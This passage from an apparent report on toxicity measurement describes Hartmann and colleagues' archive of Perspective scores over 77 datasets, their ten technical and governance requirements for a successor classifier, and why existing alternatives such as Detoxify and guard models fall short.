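Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored texts from 77 datasets with Perspective and released the results. The archive has scores for about 5.9 million texts, including those in Civil Comments and *RealToxicityPrompts*. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to see how Perspective would have scored a new model's output. It contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so some scores will become unusable as people delete their posts.

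Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor. The technical ones include fixed versions, a stated definition of what the tool measures, separate tests for each language, and scores that reflect how much people agree. The tool should also account for who is speaking and to whom. The governance requirements include open training data and annotation records, independent audits, a role for affected communities in defining toxicity, and funding from several institutions. To prevent circular evaluation, no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it.

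They judge that no existing classifier meets these requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Guard models let users supply their own definition, but the results then depend on prompts that few people record carefully. Grading with a separate classifier is not enough if both classifiers were trained on the same labels. To avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading, Welbl and colleagues filtered some of their models' output with a BERT classifier, but they trained it on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released.
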